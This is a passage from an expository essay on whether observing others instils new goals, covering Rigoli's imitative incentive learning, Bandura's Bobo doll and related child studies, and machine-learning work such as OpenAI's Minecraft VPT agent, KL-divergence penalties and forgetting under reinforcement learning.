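where r_obs is the reward the other person got and Q is what the watcher expected from that option. The watcher multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds it to Q. Someone who expects 4 points from a pattern and sees another player get 10 has an error of 6, and with a learning rate of 0.3 will expect 5.8 points from then on.

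Burke and colleagues found activity that tracked this error in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* adds causal evidence from patients with injuries there. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region, rose when participants did better than they expected, as many studies have found. But while participants watched the other player, it rose when that player did worse than expected.

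So the watchers' brains did not simply respond to another person's win as if it were their own. Burke and colleagues wonder whether the reversed signal helps people learn or whether they just enjoy seeing someone else lose, and they warn that they had no comparison without a social partner. Either way, the watchers already wanted points. An observational prediction error could improve what Rigoli calls their transition function, but it did not make them want anything new.

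If value shaping is right, an observed choice works like a small reward, so it should produce a reward signal in the watcher's brain. The signal should be largest when the demonstrator picks something the watcher thought was poor. Burke and colleagues looked for a response to surprising choices and found one in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, but none in the ventral striatum, even with a lenient statistical threshold. This is weak evidence against value shaping, because it rests on not finding a signal in 21 people, and the surprise they measured is similar but not identical to the reward signal that value shaping predicts. Najar and colleagues cite another imaging study in which watching actions did affect reward signals in the striatum.

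### Wanting the symbol or wanting the money

Rigoli has a more basic objection to the symbol experiments. Participants knew that the symbols led to money, so they may only have learned from a demonstrator's choice which symbol paid better. They would then have learned a means to something they already wanted. This is likely, since the experimenters had told both players that a given symbol was worth the same to each of them.

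Much of what people did fits Rigoli's reading. They copied skilled demonstrators and mostly ignored unskilled ones. In the third experiment, half the participants saw the demonstrator's score on an intelligence test, and only they copied the better demonstrator more than the worse one. When the researchers allowed the strength of imitation to be negative, value shaping became the best model even for people who had watched the unskilled demonstrator in the second experiment. That would mean a bad demonstrator's choice could make a symbol look worse, which makes more sense if people were using the choice as information about money than if they were adopting the demonstrator's preferences.

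An experimenter could remove the information by telling participants that the symbols paid out differently for each player. The study with slot machines and hidden foods came close to this, and its participants mostly kept their own tastes.

Another way is to study tastes, where no answer is correct. In a study that Rigoli describes, people chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. They then made such choices on behalf of a partner and learned after each one what the partner would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had shifted towards the partner's. The sums and dates were on the screen, so participants didn't need the partner to learn which option paid more, and the shift looks more like a change in values. But the participants were acting as well as observing, and each sign of the partner's approval may have rewarded them for choosing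 as the partner would.

In the best-known study of "goal contagion", people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money harder themselves, but only if they already cared a good deal about it. The reading seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had, so the result does not settle whether watching others changes what people value.

### A test from animal research

Devaluation can also show whether an animal wants something for its own sake. In one experiment that Rigoli reports, rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so they stopped wanting sugar water. When the rats were later offered a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water, they pressed it. They should have had no reason to do so if they valued the cue only as a sign that sugar water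 was coming, so they had come to value the cue as an end in itself.

This kind of learning, called conditioned reinforcement, requires some experience of the cue alongside a reward, whether the learner's own or someone else's. In imitative incentive learning, in Rigoli's sense, the learner only needs to see someone pursuing the thing.

Even in rats, the line between means and ends is blurred. In another experiment, animals stopped responding to a cue once the food it signalled had lost its value, but kept responding to a second cue that had been paired only with the first. Rigoli takes the first cue to be partly a means and partly an end. Ends acquired this way can also fade, since a cue that never again comes with a reward gradually becomes less attractive.

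One study of watching came close to passing this test. Children watched other children do a task, see a visual cue and then get a reward. Later the watchers were more likely than children in a comparison group to do something that produced the cue, though it no longer brought a reward. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, treat the result as support for the idea that the cue had become a reward in its own right. In his later review, Rigoli more cautiously notes that the children may have worked for the cue because they associated it with the reward, and that nobody had made the reward less desirable to find out. He knows of no study of this kind that has done so.

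### The plastic discs

Rigoli considers a different experiment the best evidence for imitative incentive learning. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, studied six children aged three to five. They first checked that the children would not work for a small plastic disc (a piece of string, for one child). Food increased correct answers on tasks the children had already mastered, but discs did not, nor did they help with new tasks.

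Each child then did a different task next to another child. A partition hid the other child's work, but not the discs the other child received. The watching child got none, however well they did. This went on until the watcher repeatedly asked for discs or tried to grab them. When the researchers went back to the first tasks, all six children worked for discs, on both old and new material.

Watching changed the children's motivation more than their skill. According to Greer, Dudek and Chang (2024), in *Observation, Language Learning, and Development*, many or nearly all of the children's answers on the new tasks were right as soon as the watching phase ended. The children had evidently learned the answers from the teacher's earlier corrections but, before watching, had not bothered to give them for a disc. The discs also worked as rewards outside the task in which the children had seen someone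 get them. In one later study, metal discs still worked more than a month afterwards.

Rigoli thinks the experiment avoids both problems that weaken the other experiments. The disc had never come with any other reward, so the children had no known reason to want it as a means to something else. He also states that the watching children did nothing while they watched, so no reward or punishment could have shaped their behaviour.

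That second point is wrong. The children worked throughout the watching phase and got nothing for it, while the child beside them collected discs. They may have come to want discs because someone was refusing to give them any, rather than because they adopted the other child's goal. Greer and colleagues, who include both researchers from the original study, now think the refusal probably produces the effect, and they have named the procedure observational conditioning-by-denial. During the procedure, the adults ignore all crying, asking and grabbing.

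Being denied an object doesn't seem to make it rewarding to a child unless another child is present. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* describes an experiment in which three preschoolers first sat beside an empty chair and weren't allowed to have the strings or toothpicks in a cup in front of it. The objects became rewards only after the preschoolers repeated the procedure with another child in the chair. More recently, Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano had three preschoolers watch an adult receive the objects and then watch another child receive them. Again, the objects became rewards only after the preschoolers watched the other child.

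These results narrow down the explanation, but each comes from three children. In both experiments the version with another child came second, so the watchers had already been through one round of refusal, which may have added to the effect. That earlier round can't fully explain the effect, because the six children in the original experiment came to want the discs without first going through a round beside an adult or an empty chair.

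The failure with adults can be interpreted in more than one way. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that people are most likely to take on the aims of those who are similar to them, skilled, of high status or, for children, intent on teaching. A classmate is more similar to a preschooler than an adult is, though the adult probably has more skill and status. Rivalry would explain the result just as well, since a four-year-old may mind when a classmate gets more than they do but not when an adult does. If so, the child wants equal treatment, and the disc is a means to it.

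A better comparison would let the watcher see another child work for discs while the watcher gets a different reward that they like just as much. If the watcher still came to want discs, being refused them would be an unlikely reason. The experimenter could then apply something like the rats' test by removing other reasons the watcher might have for wanting discs. For instance, the watcher could learn that discs can't be exchanged for anything and see that the other child no longer gets any. If the watcher then kept working for discs longer than a child who had never watched, that would be much better evidence that the watcher had acquired a new end from someone else.

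## What children do when the demonstrator is gone and the rewards change

The best-known experiments on learning by watching are Albert Bandura's, done at Stanford in the 1960s. In them, adults attacked a Bobo doll, an inflatable figure that rights itself when knocked over. Researchers already knew that children copy an adult who is in the room with them. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested whether children would still copy the adult in a new place after the adult had left.

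### The doll in another room

The researchers studied 36 boys and 36 girls aged three to five. A third of the children watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one, and a third watched nobody. They first rated how aggressive each child usually was at nursery school, then spread children with similar ratings across the three groups.

Each child who watched an adult sat in one corner of a room making pictures with potato prints and stickers, while the adult sat in the opposite corner with a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot doll. Some children saw a quiet adult who ignored the doll. Others saw an aggressive adult who turned to it after about a minute and spent the rest of the ten minutes sitting on it and punching its nose, hitting its head with the mallet, tossing it in the air and kicking it about the room. The researchers chose odd acts because children punch such dolls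 anyway, so an ordinary punch would have been poor evidence of copying.

The experimenter then took each child to a room away from the main nursery building, and many of the children thought they had left the school grounds. On the way, she let the child start playing with some attractive toys, then took the toys away after about two minutes so that every child had some reason to be cross. The last room held a smaller doll, a mallet, dart guns, a tea set, crayons and other toys. An observer behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour for 20 minutes, in 240 intervals of five seconds.

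Of the 24 children who had seen the aggressive adult, 22 performed some of the unusual acts. About 70% of the other children performed none. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* gives the average scores for copied physical aggression among those who had watched an attack:

| | Watched a man | Watched a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 25.8 | 12.4 |
| Girls | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Each figure is an average for six children, so one or two unusually aggressive boys could account for much of the difference between 25.8 and 12.4. Boys did copy more physical aggression than girls overall, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but both copied the adult's hostile remarks about equally.

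The copying was quite specific. Children who had seen the attack punched the doll and played with the dart guns no more than the other children did, but they used the adult's phrases. About a third of them also repeated the adult's non-aggressive remarks, which no child in the other groups made.

After watching, one boy said, "I want to sock like Al," while other children objected that the woman was not behaving as a lady should. The boy sounds as if he had taken on a new aim, which would be a case of what Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, but he may have already enjoyed hitting things before he saw Al do it.

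The demonstrator had left by the time of the test, but the experimenter stayed in the room, doing paperwork in a far corner, because some children would otherwise have refused to remain or left early. A four-year-old who kicks a doll in front of an adult and hears no objection may well conclude that kicking is allowed. Bandura and colleagues thought that the demonstrator's attack on the doll might itself have suggested permission. The experiment therefore tests behaviour in a new place better than it tests behaviour without an audience.

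### A toy made to be hit

Critics have long complained that a Bobo doll is made to be hit. In his narration to a film of the experiments, Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, Bandura replies that you would test how well bombardiers have learned to bomb by giving them practice targets, not San Francisco. This is a good defence of the doll as a test of whether the children learned the acts. But a bombardier who hits every practice target may have no wish to bomb anybody, and we likewise can't tell from the children's scores what they would do to another child.

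The doll was also new to many children. The British psychologist Guy Cumberbatch reported that children who had never played with one were five times as likely to imitate the attack as children who had. Novelty may explain why the children relied on the adult, since a child who doesn't know what a toy is for has good reason to do what the last person did with it, and less reason after playing with it for an afternoon. It can't explain why they used the adult's particular acts, because the comparison group met the same doll and hardly ever used them.

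The children may also have been trying to do what the experimenter wanted. The psychologist Grant Noble described a child who arrived at a laboratory for a study of this kind and told her mother that this was the doll they had to hit. Comparison with the children who had watched nobody cannot rule this out, because those children had no performance to mistake for an instruction. A wish to please would therefore produce the same difference between the groups as a wish to hit.

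Watching can also weaken or strengthen a child's restraint without teaching a particular act. *Origins of Aggression* (Bandura, 1973) summarises a later experiment in which different children saw the attack live, on film or performed by a cartoon character. The cartoon was somewhat less effective at teaching the particular acts, but just as effective at releasing aggression in general.

Children also picked up restraint from adults. In the 1961 experiment, girls who had watched a quiet adult used the mallet aggressively 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times for girls who had watched nobody. Children who had seen a quiet adult also spent more than twice as long sitting without touching any toy as those who had seen an attack. This restraint is hard to call a copy of the adult's actions, because the adult had been building with a construction set. The children may have learned a general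 idea of how to behave in such rooms.

### Rewarded, punished or neither

In 1965 Bandura showed 66 children, half of them boys, one of three films of an adult attacking the doll with unusual acts and phrases. The films differed only in what happened to the attacker afterwards. In one, according to Texas Wesleyan University's account, a second adult called the attacker a strong champion and gave the attacker sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult scolded and hit the attacker. The third film stopped after the attack, so those children saw no consequences.

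The experimenter then left each child alone with the doll and other toys, without instructions. Children who had seen the attacker punished imitated the attack much less than the rest. Those who had seen the attacker rewarded with praise and sweets imitated it about as much as those who had seen no consequences. Boys imitated it more than girls did.

In a second test, the experimenter asked each child to show what the adult in the film had done. The experimenter gave out stickers and juice for every act the child reproduced, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. The differences between the three groups disappeared, and the difference between boys and girls became much smaller. The children who had imitated less in the first test had evidently remembered the attack as well as the others.

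On this basis, psychologists distinguish between learning a behaviour and performing it. Macmillan's textbook compares this distinction with Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze with no food and showed how well they knew it only once food appeared. The children in Bandura's study had learned the behaviour before anyone rewarded them, and the consequences they expected affected only whether they performed it. Older theories of imitation held instead that children learn to copy because someone rewards them for copying.

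This finding makes it hard to judge a child's commitment to a behaviour from whether they imitate it. A child who doesn't imitate may still remember the whole behaviour and perform it later if it is rewarded, while one who does may be imitating to get the juice.

Suppose v is how much a child enjoys attacking the doll, f is how much punishment the child expects, and i is the value of the juice and stickers. The child attacks if

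v + i > f

In the first test, *i* was zero, and *f* was high for the children who had seen a punishment. In the second, *i* was positive, and *f* must have fallen close to zero because an adult was asking for the attack. A child who slightly disliked hitting things, with *v* at −1 and *i* at 3, would attack as readily as one who loved it. The incentive in the second test was large enough to override a child's own inclination, so the test measures memory well but can't show whether the three groups wanted to attack the doll equally.

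The second test also introduced a reward, a direct request and an adult's approval all at once. A group that received the request without the juice would have shown how much the juice mattered. The lack of such a group weakens the claim that rewards in particular led the children to perform the acts, but not the conclusion that they had learned them.

Another problem is that children were rewarded for attacking the doll. A better test of commitment would offer them a sticker for leaving it alone. The closest thing in the 1965 experiment was the film in which the model was punished, which gave children a reason to hold back, and many did. Even this doesn't prove that they lacked commitment. They had only seen someone else punished, and a child who badly wanted to copy the model might still prefer not to get hit.

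### Months later

A teaching handout from ShortCutsTV (2017) concludes that the effects of watching violence are "simply mimicry" and very short-lived. It relies on a 2009 experiment by Barlett and colleagues, in which aggressive thoughts and feelings faded in under four minutes, while raised heart rate and aggressive behaviour took four to nine minutes to fade. The experimenters measured aggression by how much hot sauce participants gave to someone who disliked spicy food.

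But those participants had played a violent video game that didn't demonstrate pouring hot sauce, so the experiment measured how long arousal lasts. A child could calm down within ten minutes and still remember months later how to sit on a doll and punch its nose.

Effects lasted much longer in experiments that tested the copied acts themselves. Hicks (1965), in *Imitation and Retention of Film-Mediated Aggressive Peer and Adult Models*, showed young children films of an aggressive man, woman, boy or girl, and tested the children soon afterwards and again about six months later. The boy had the most influence at first, but the man's influence lasted longest.

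*The Effect of Rehearsal Delay on Long-Term Imitation of Filmed Aggression* (1973) varied how soon children could act on what they had seen. One group played straight after a film, another a day later and the third a week later. All the children returned after another seven days, and again after four to five months. The film influenced the children's play in all three groups, although the researchers had expected a delay to weaken imitation.

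At the last session, how much children remembered of the film was unrelated to how much they imitated it. We would expect this from Bandura's distinction between remembering an act and being inclined to do it. It also makes it unlikely that the children who still imitated after several months simply had the best memories.

These long delays are weaker evidence about watching than they seem. Before the last session of the 1973 experiment, every child had already played in the same situation twice. Hicks had also tested the children in his study once before the long wait. The children may have remembered their own games as much as the film. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a group that saw the film but had no chance to act on it until months later. The children in the 1973 experiment also returned to a familiar room and toys, which could have reminded them of a game they would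 never have started at home.

### Behaviour that costs something

The doll studies pass the first check fairly well, and the 1961 experiment tested children in a different place from where they had watched the demonstrator. But children lose nothing by attacking a doll, and they probably enjoy it. We learn more from behaviour that requires a child to give something up.

Bandura and Walter Mischel, also in 1965, studied children's choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. They picked children who strongly preferred one or the other. Some then watched an adult who made the opposite choices, and others got a description of such an adult. *Your wish is my command!* (2014), a later experiment on patience, reports that the children moved towards the adult's choices, whichever reward they had first preferred. The children were in the fourth and fifth grades, so about ten years old,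 though the 2014 paper gives their ages as four and five. The live adult and the description worked about equally well at first, but four to five weeks later only the children who had seen the live adult still showed the effect.

Any group picked for its extreme preferences will tend to look more moderate when retested, with or without a demonstrator. Bandura and Mischel controlled for this with a comparison group that saw no demonstrator.

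The children who became less patient are the more interesting ones, because a child who learns to wait gets a bigger prize, which is part of the reason to keep waiting. A child who used to wait but now takes the small reward at once gives up a larger one that he or she wanted a little earlier. That looks like a change in what the child values, but it could also be a change in belief, because an adult who turns down the larger prize may give the impression that it isn't worth the wait or won't come.

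*Your wish is my command!* tried to teach patience through stories to 83 children of about three. Parents read their child a picture book every night for a week. In two versions of the book, a patient prince or princess waited for a large present while an impatient one settled for a lollipop. One of these versions gave the patient character the child's own name. The control story didn't involve waiting. Before and after that week, the experimenter left each child with a small gift box and promised a larger one as well if the child went 15 minutes without peeking.

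| Story | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient character with the child's name | 7.94 minutes | 8.21 minutes |
| Patient character with another name | 7.18 minutes | 8.03 minutes |
| No waiting in the story | 8.29 minutes | 7.96 minutes |

None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. The researchers repeated the analysis without the thirty children who could not improve because they had waited the full 15 minutes the first time. The rest waited longer the second time, but this was just as true of those who had heard the control story.

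The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Waits varied so much from child to child that the final averages of two groups would have had to differ by about three and a half minutes to show a clear effect. Waiting also takes ability. Children who used words about time more accurately waited longer, even after the researchers allowed for age, so a three-year-old might admire the patient princess and still be unable to keep the lid on the box. Still, seven readings, each with a reward at the end, produced no detectable change, although they gave children much more exposure than a single adult's performance would. Together with the fading effect of the verbal description in Bandura and Mischel's experiment, this suggests that a character in a story is much less effective than a person in the room at teaching children patience.

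In 1975, Mark Lepper, Gerald Sagotsky and Jill Mailer studied the standards that children set for themselves. In experiments of this type, a child plays a game, sees a demonstrator take a prize only for high scores or for almost any score, and then decides when to take prizes himself. Nobody stops him from taking more than the standard allows, so a child who keeps to a strict standard gives up prizes he could have had. Lepper and colleagues reported that standards learned this way carried over to other situations and persisted. This comes closer to a commitment than anything in the doll studies, because the child has to apply a rule against his own immediate interest. But a child who thinks the rule is just how the game is played would do the same, much as some children tap a puzzle box because they believe everybody ought to.

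### When the adult's words and deeds conflict

Giving to others is the clearest case of a behaviour that requires a child to give something up, and researchers such as David Rosenhan and Glenn White had already studied it with donation games. In 1975 J. Philippe Rushton published an experiment in which 140 children aged 7 to 11 won tokens in a game and could keep them or give some to a poor child. They first watched an adult play either generously or selfishly. The adult also recommended giving, recommended keeping, or did neither.

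The adult's actions influenced the children more than the adult's words did. Children who had seen a selfish adult gave little, even when that adult had praised generosity. Those who had seen a generous adult gave 85% more than usual, whether or not the adult had preached giving. When the adult gave tokens away but recommended selfishness, the children still gave 49% more than usual.

When the children played again eight weeks later, the adult's example still had an effect. Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity* also notes this, but puts the gap at six weeks. The most generous children were those who had seen the adult give without comment. They gave 31% more than children who had seen the same generosity and also heard a sermon. One plausible reason is that the sermon made giving look like something the adult wanted from them, which would matter less once the adult had been gone for two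 months. Rushton's figures alone can't confirm this.

Of the experiments with children here, Rushton's is among the best evidence that a behaviour learned by watching can last even when the child has to give something up and the only visible benefit goes to somebody else. But the children played the same game again, so the setting changed little, and the tokens bought the same things as before. A child who gives away two tokens out of ten when the prize is a pencil might give none when it is a bicycle. Some of the children may also have given tokens away because they remembered that people did so in this game.

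Other evidence suggests that preaching can work. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, appeals to empathy increased children's donations, whoever made them. The children gave anonymously, which ought to have freed them from any wish to impress. Yet in one experiment, an adult whom the researchers introduced as a possible future teacher at the school, and who might therefore one day have direct control over the children, made them more generous, while a principal from another school did not. Children may therefore take account of an adult's power even when no one can see what they give, much as Kelman's students could have a speaker in mind who was no longer watching them.

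## What new rewards do to imitated behaviour in machines

Rushton's children kept giving tokens away even though this left them with fewer for themselves. The robots that copied people had no competing reward. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to add one. It trained an agent to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos, then trained it further on a reward the researchers chose.

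### Minecraft from other people's videos

A Minecraft player starts with nothing and turns raw materials into better and better tools. The agent saw the ordinary game screen and chose key presses and mouse movements at each step, with 20 steps a second, which made learning by trial and error nearly hopeless. To get one log, a player already facing a tree has to hit it for 60 steps in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

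Online videos don't show which keys people pressed. The researchers therefore paid players to record 1,962 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements, and used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model to label the actions in a video. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not seen. They then gathered about 270,000 hours of online video, kept the 70,000 or so that were free of channel logos and other game modes, and used the model to fill in the actions. Finally, they trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behavioural cloning. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of paid play would have been enough to train the labelling model.

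The cloned policy chopped down trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals, ate mushrooms and raided village chests. It could also climb by jumping and quickly putting a block under itself. But it was still a poor player, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour on average, while the paid players made 5.44. Early versions also exaggerated people's tendency to pause. People take no action about 35% of the time, perhaps because they are waiting for something or are away from the keyboard, but the clone was often idle more than 95% of the time. To address this, the researchers cut idle frames from its training data.

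In a side experiment, the researchers also trained a version of the model on the players' spoken commentary so that it could take instructions. It explored more, or collected more seeds, when asked to. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was asked for a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players would have done. In those cases the copied habit was stronger than the instruction, though an instruction is only an incentive if something depends on following it.

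Baker and colleagues gave an agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20. It earned points for each item needed along the way, from 1 for a wooden pickaxe to 8 for the diamond one. An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the cloned policy learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. The best agent had an extra round of cloning on videos of the first minutes of new games, then played about 1.3 million games with the reward. The table compares how often this agent and people with the same goal got each item.

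| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

### A penalty for changing

The best agent also had help in holding on to what it had copied. Throughout the reward training, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the policy from before that training, π₀, and penalised the new policy π for moving away from it. In a situation s, the penalty was

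ρ Σ π₀(a | s) log [ π₀(a | s) / π(a | s) ]

where the sum runs over all possible actions a, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. Without the ρ, this quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies behave identically.

Suppose the frozen policy opens a furnace 10% of the time when standing in front of one. If the new policy does so 5% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.02. At 0.1% it is 0.37, and as the probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. So the new policy can change its behaviour a good deal, but it is penalised heavily for giving up anything the frozen policy sometimes did.

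The reward couldn't protect a skill that the agent had not yet had occasion to use. The cloned policy had learned from videos of people smelting iron, but it never got far enough to smelt any itself. In the early games, none of its rewards depended on furnaces. Training improved its tree-chopping, and each adjustment to the network could damage skills stored in the same connections. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

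When Baker and colleagues left out the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games. The agent got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before the reward training. The researchers think it had forgotten how to make a wooden pickaxe by the time it could have used one. They infer this from where progress stopped; giving the agent the materials and a crafting table would test it more directly. The comparison is also imperfect. The agent needed a lower learning rate without the penalty, so the researchers tried five and used the best, and they ran each version only once. Still, the difference between four basic items and a diamond pickaxe is hard to attribute to luck.

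Learning from seventy thousand hours of other people's play gave the agent a starting point that random behaviour could not, but it did nothing to protect the copied behaviour once a reward began to reshape the network. The agent probably lost an ability rather than an aim, though, since being unable to make a pickaxe is different from deciding not to make one. The reward also favoured something that players in the videos do themselves. The experiment shows how easily training can wipe out copied skills, but it is weaker evidence about whether a machine would give up a copied aim that it could still pursue.

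### Learning beside an expert

An agent can also watch others while earning its own rewards. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) put learners in a small grid world with expert agents. Each agent earned a point for stepping on three goal tiles in the right order and lost 1.5 points for a mistake. The tiles looked alike, so a learner could find the order only by risking the penalty or by watching an expert.

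Ordinary reinforcement learners ignored the experts. They stepped on one tile, which always earned a point, and stopped. The reason lies in how such an agent learns. Each update to the network is a sum of terms of the form

(change that would make action a_t more likely) × R_t

where R_t is the reward that came after the action. A learner that watches an expert do something clever, but earns nothing itself, has R_t = 0 at every step. Every term is then zero, and the demonstration leaves no trace.

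Ndousse and colleagues gave the learners a second task, predicting what they would see next. Doing this well requires some grasp of what the expert is about to do, so the learners now learned from watching even when they received no reward. Most of them did better than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed it once it had found the order. They also did better than agents trained by imitation when the researchers moved them to unfamiliar mazes with new experts.

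But they depended on having someone to follow. One learner the researchers tracked through training could at first also solve the task alone. After about 500,000 games with experts always present, its solo performance got worse, and it avoided the tiles when no expert was around. When the researchers instead switched it to 75% solo games and 25% games with experts, it kept both skills and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

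The learners followed experts because doing so earned them more reward. When mistakes carried no penalty, agents did not come to rely on experts. In people we might call that opportunism, and it would be odd to say these agents adopted the experts' aims when they had the same reward from the start.

Bhoopchand and colleagues built on this work with their agent that visits spheres in a hidden order. During training, they made the expert vanish and reappear at random, so that an agent that could only follow would lose points when left alone. An agent trained with the expert always present scored badly as soon as the expert left. The one trained with interruptions kept going for several stretches of 900 steps, although no training game had lasted more than 1,800.

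The agent also copied the expert very faithfully. Each set of spheres could be visited in either direction for the same reward, and the expert demonstrated only one. Over 1,000 trials, every full circuit the agent made went in the direction it had seen. This shows that the information came from the expert, but not how firmly the agent would stick to that direction, since the other offered no greater reward. Raising the reward for the opposite direction after the expert leaves would test that.

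In a narrow sense, this passes the first of the three checks. But according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, the connections in the network stay fixed during the tests. The agent holds the route in a short-term memory, somewhat as you might hold a phone number in your head. In the next game, the spheres are in different places and the order is new, so the route no longer helps.

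From one game to the next, the agent keeps its tendency to find an expert, follow it and remember where it went, but not the behaviour it copies. It learned this tendency from its own rewards over many games, and no expert ever demonstrated it.

In a small, flat world where the task never got harder, even the tendency to follow faded. After learning to remember, the agent learned to find the order by experiment, and then scored higher than the expert whether or not the expert was there. Agents trained without an expert never got that far. Here too, the copied behaviour helped the agent reach rewards it would otherwise not have found, and the agent then learned something better from those rewards, which replaced what it had copied.

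### Forgetting less

Reinforcement learning has since become a common last step in training robots, after imitation. RialTo, a 2024 system, scans a real room into a simulator, brings in demonstrations from the real robot, trains a policy there with rewards and transfers it back to the robot. He and Xu report that across eight tasks, its robustness was more than 67 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained by imitation alone.

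Rewarding a robot for doing a copied task well shows whether practice necessarily erodes what it learned from demonstrations, though not whether it would keep doing the task for a smaller reward. The erosion seems to depend on what else limits changes to the network. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a policy for steering a robot around obstacles. Removing the divergence penalty improved the results, the opposite of what happened in Minecraft, probably because the robot needed to change its behaviour around obstacle layouts that were rare in its earlier data. But other restraints remained during training. The researchers had frozen the part of the network that processes camera images and most of the part that plans the path, and they limited how far each update could move the policy.

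Reinforcement learning may also, by its nature, disturb existing behaviour less than cloning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models a new task in one of two ways and measured what happened to their older skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else, which is behavioural cloning applied to a model that already knows a lot. In on-policy reinforcement learning, used here without a divergence penalty, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. A small language model learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a can. For the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept nearly all of their older skills, while the fine-tuned ones lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small gains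 from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older skills.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to find one close to what it already does. They demonstrated this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind. If the network already tends to answer "4" for a picture of an 8, rewarding even digits doesn't change that answer. But training it to copy a teacher who labelled the same picture "2" pushes it towards a different answer that is no more correct.

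The divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the digit experiment and 71% among the language models. The researchers then found the set of correct digit labels closest to the network's existing answers. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So learning from someone else's answers does damage when they are far from what the learner would have said, not simply because they came from someone else.

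This is compatible with the Minecraft result, where an agent that learned from its own attempts forgot a great deal, because forgetting less than with fine-tuning can still mean forgetting a lot. The Minecraft agent played over a million games, and it hardly ever used the skills it lost, so its own attempts gave it no chance to keep them up. Shenfeld and colleagues measured old skills that had little to do with the new task.

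Other recent work also finds that reward training tends to leave much of a language model unchanged. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports small, gradual changes, mostly in formatting-related features near the network's output. Adjusting those features directly produced about 80% of the improvement from training. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can also add new abilities.

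Small changes can nevertheless alter habits that nobody meant to touch. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is among a model's answers equals

Cov(w, z)

where z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a joke, and 60% of the answers with jokes are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If a round of training multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8, the share with jokes rises from 50% to 52%, though no reward mentioned jokes. Over many rounds, a habit that the model picked up from human writing could spread or die out in this way. The researchers found that the equation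 closely tracked how traits changed in real training runs. A copied habit that survives reward training may therefore have survived only because it happened to go along with success.

### Restraint from outside

Suppose a penalty keeps a robot sorting eggs by colour when a new reward favours speed. The robot can still count as committed to sorting, because on the definition used here it shouldn't matter where a disposition came from. Similarly, people who are tidy because their parents nagged them are still tidy.

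The trouble is that the penalty isn't part of the robot. *Beyond Imitation* gives its usual form, which reverses the roles of the two policies in the Minecraft formula:

β Σ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

For a single choice, one can work out exactly what the best policy under this penalty does. It takes the old odds of each option and multiplies them by

exp(extra reward / β)

Suppose the robot starts out sorting 99% of the time, and packing without sorting earns one extra point. After training with β = 1, it still sorts 97% of the time. With β = 0.2 it sorts 40% of the time, and with β = 0.1, less than 1%. The demonstrations and the extra reward were the same in each case, so how steadfast the robot looks depended on the engineer's choice of β.

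In the Minecraft experiment, the penalty was meant to preserve useful skills until they led to rewards. The researchers gradually weakened it so that the agent could eventually pursue the reward however far this took it from human play. They started the penalty's weight, ρ, at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which leaves about 0.027 at the end.

A divergence penalty also preserves the demonstrator's actions when it should preserve their goal. Because it compares actions, it discourages any change in what the robot does, even one that would serve the goal better. If a new carton made the old way of sorting useless, a robot that wanted sorted eggs would change its method, but the penalty would discourage the change. It would preserve a bad habit from the recordings just as strongly.

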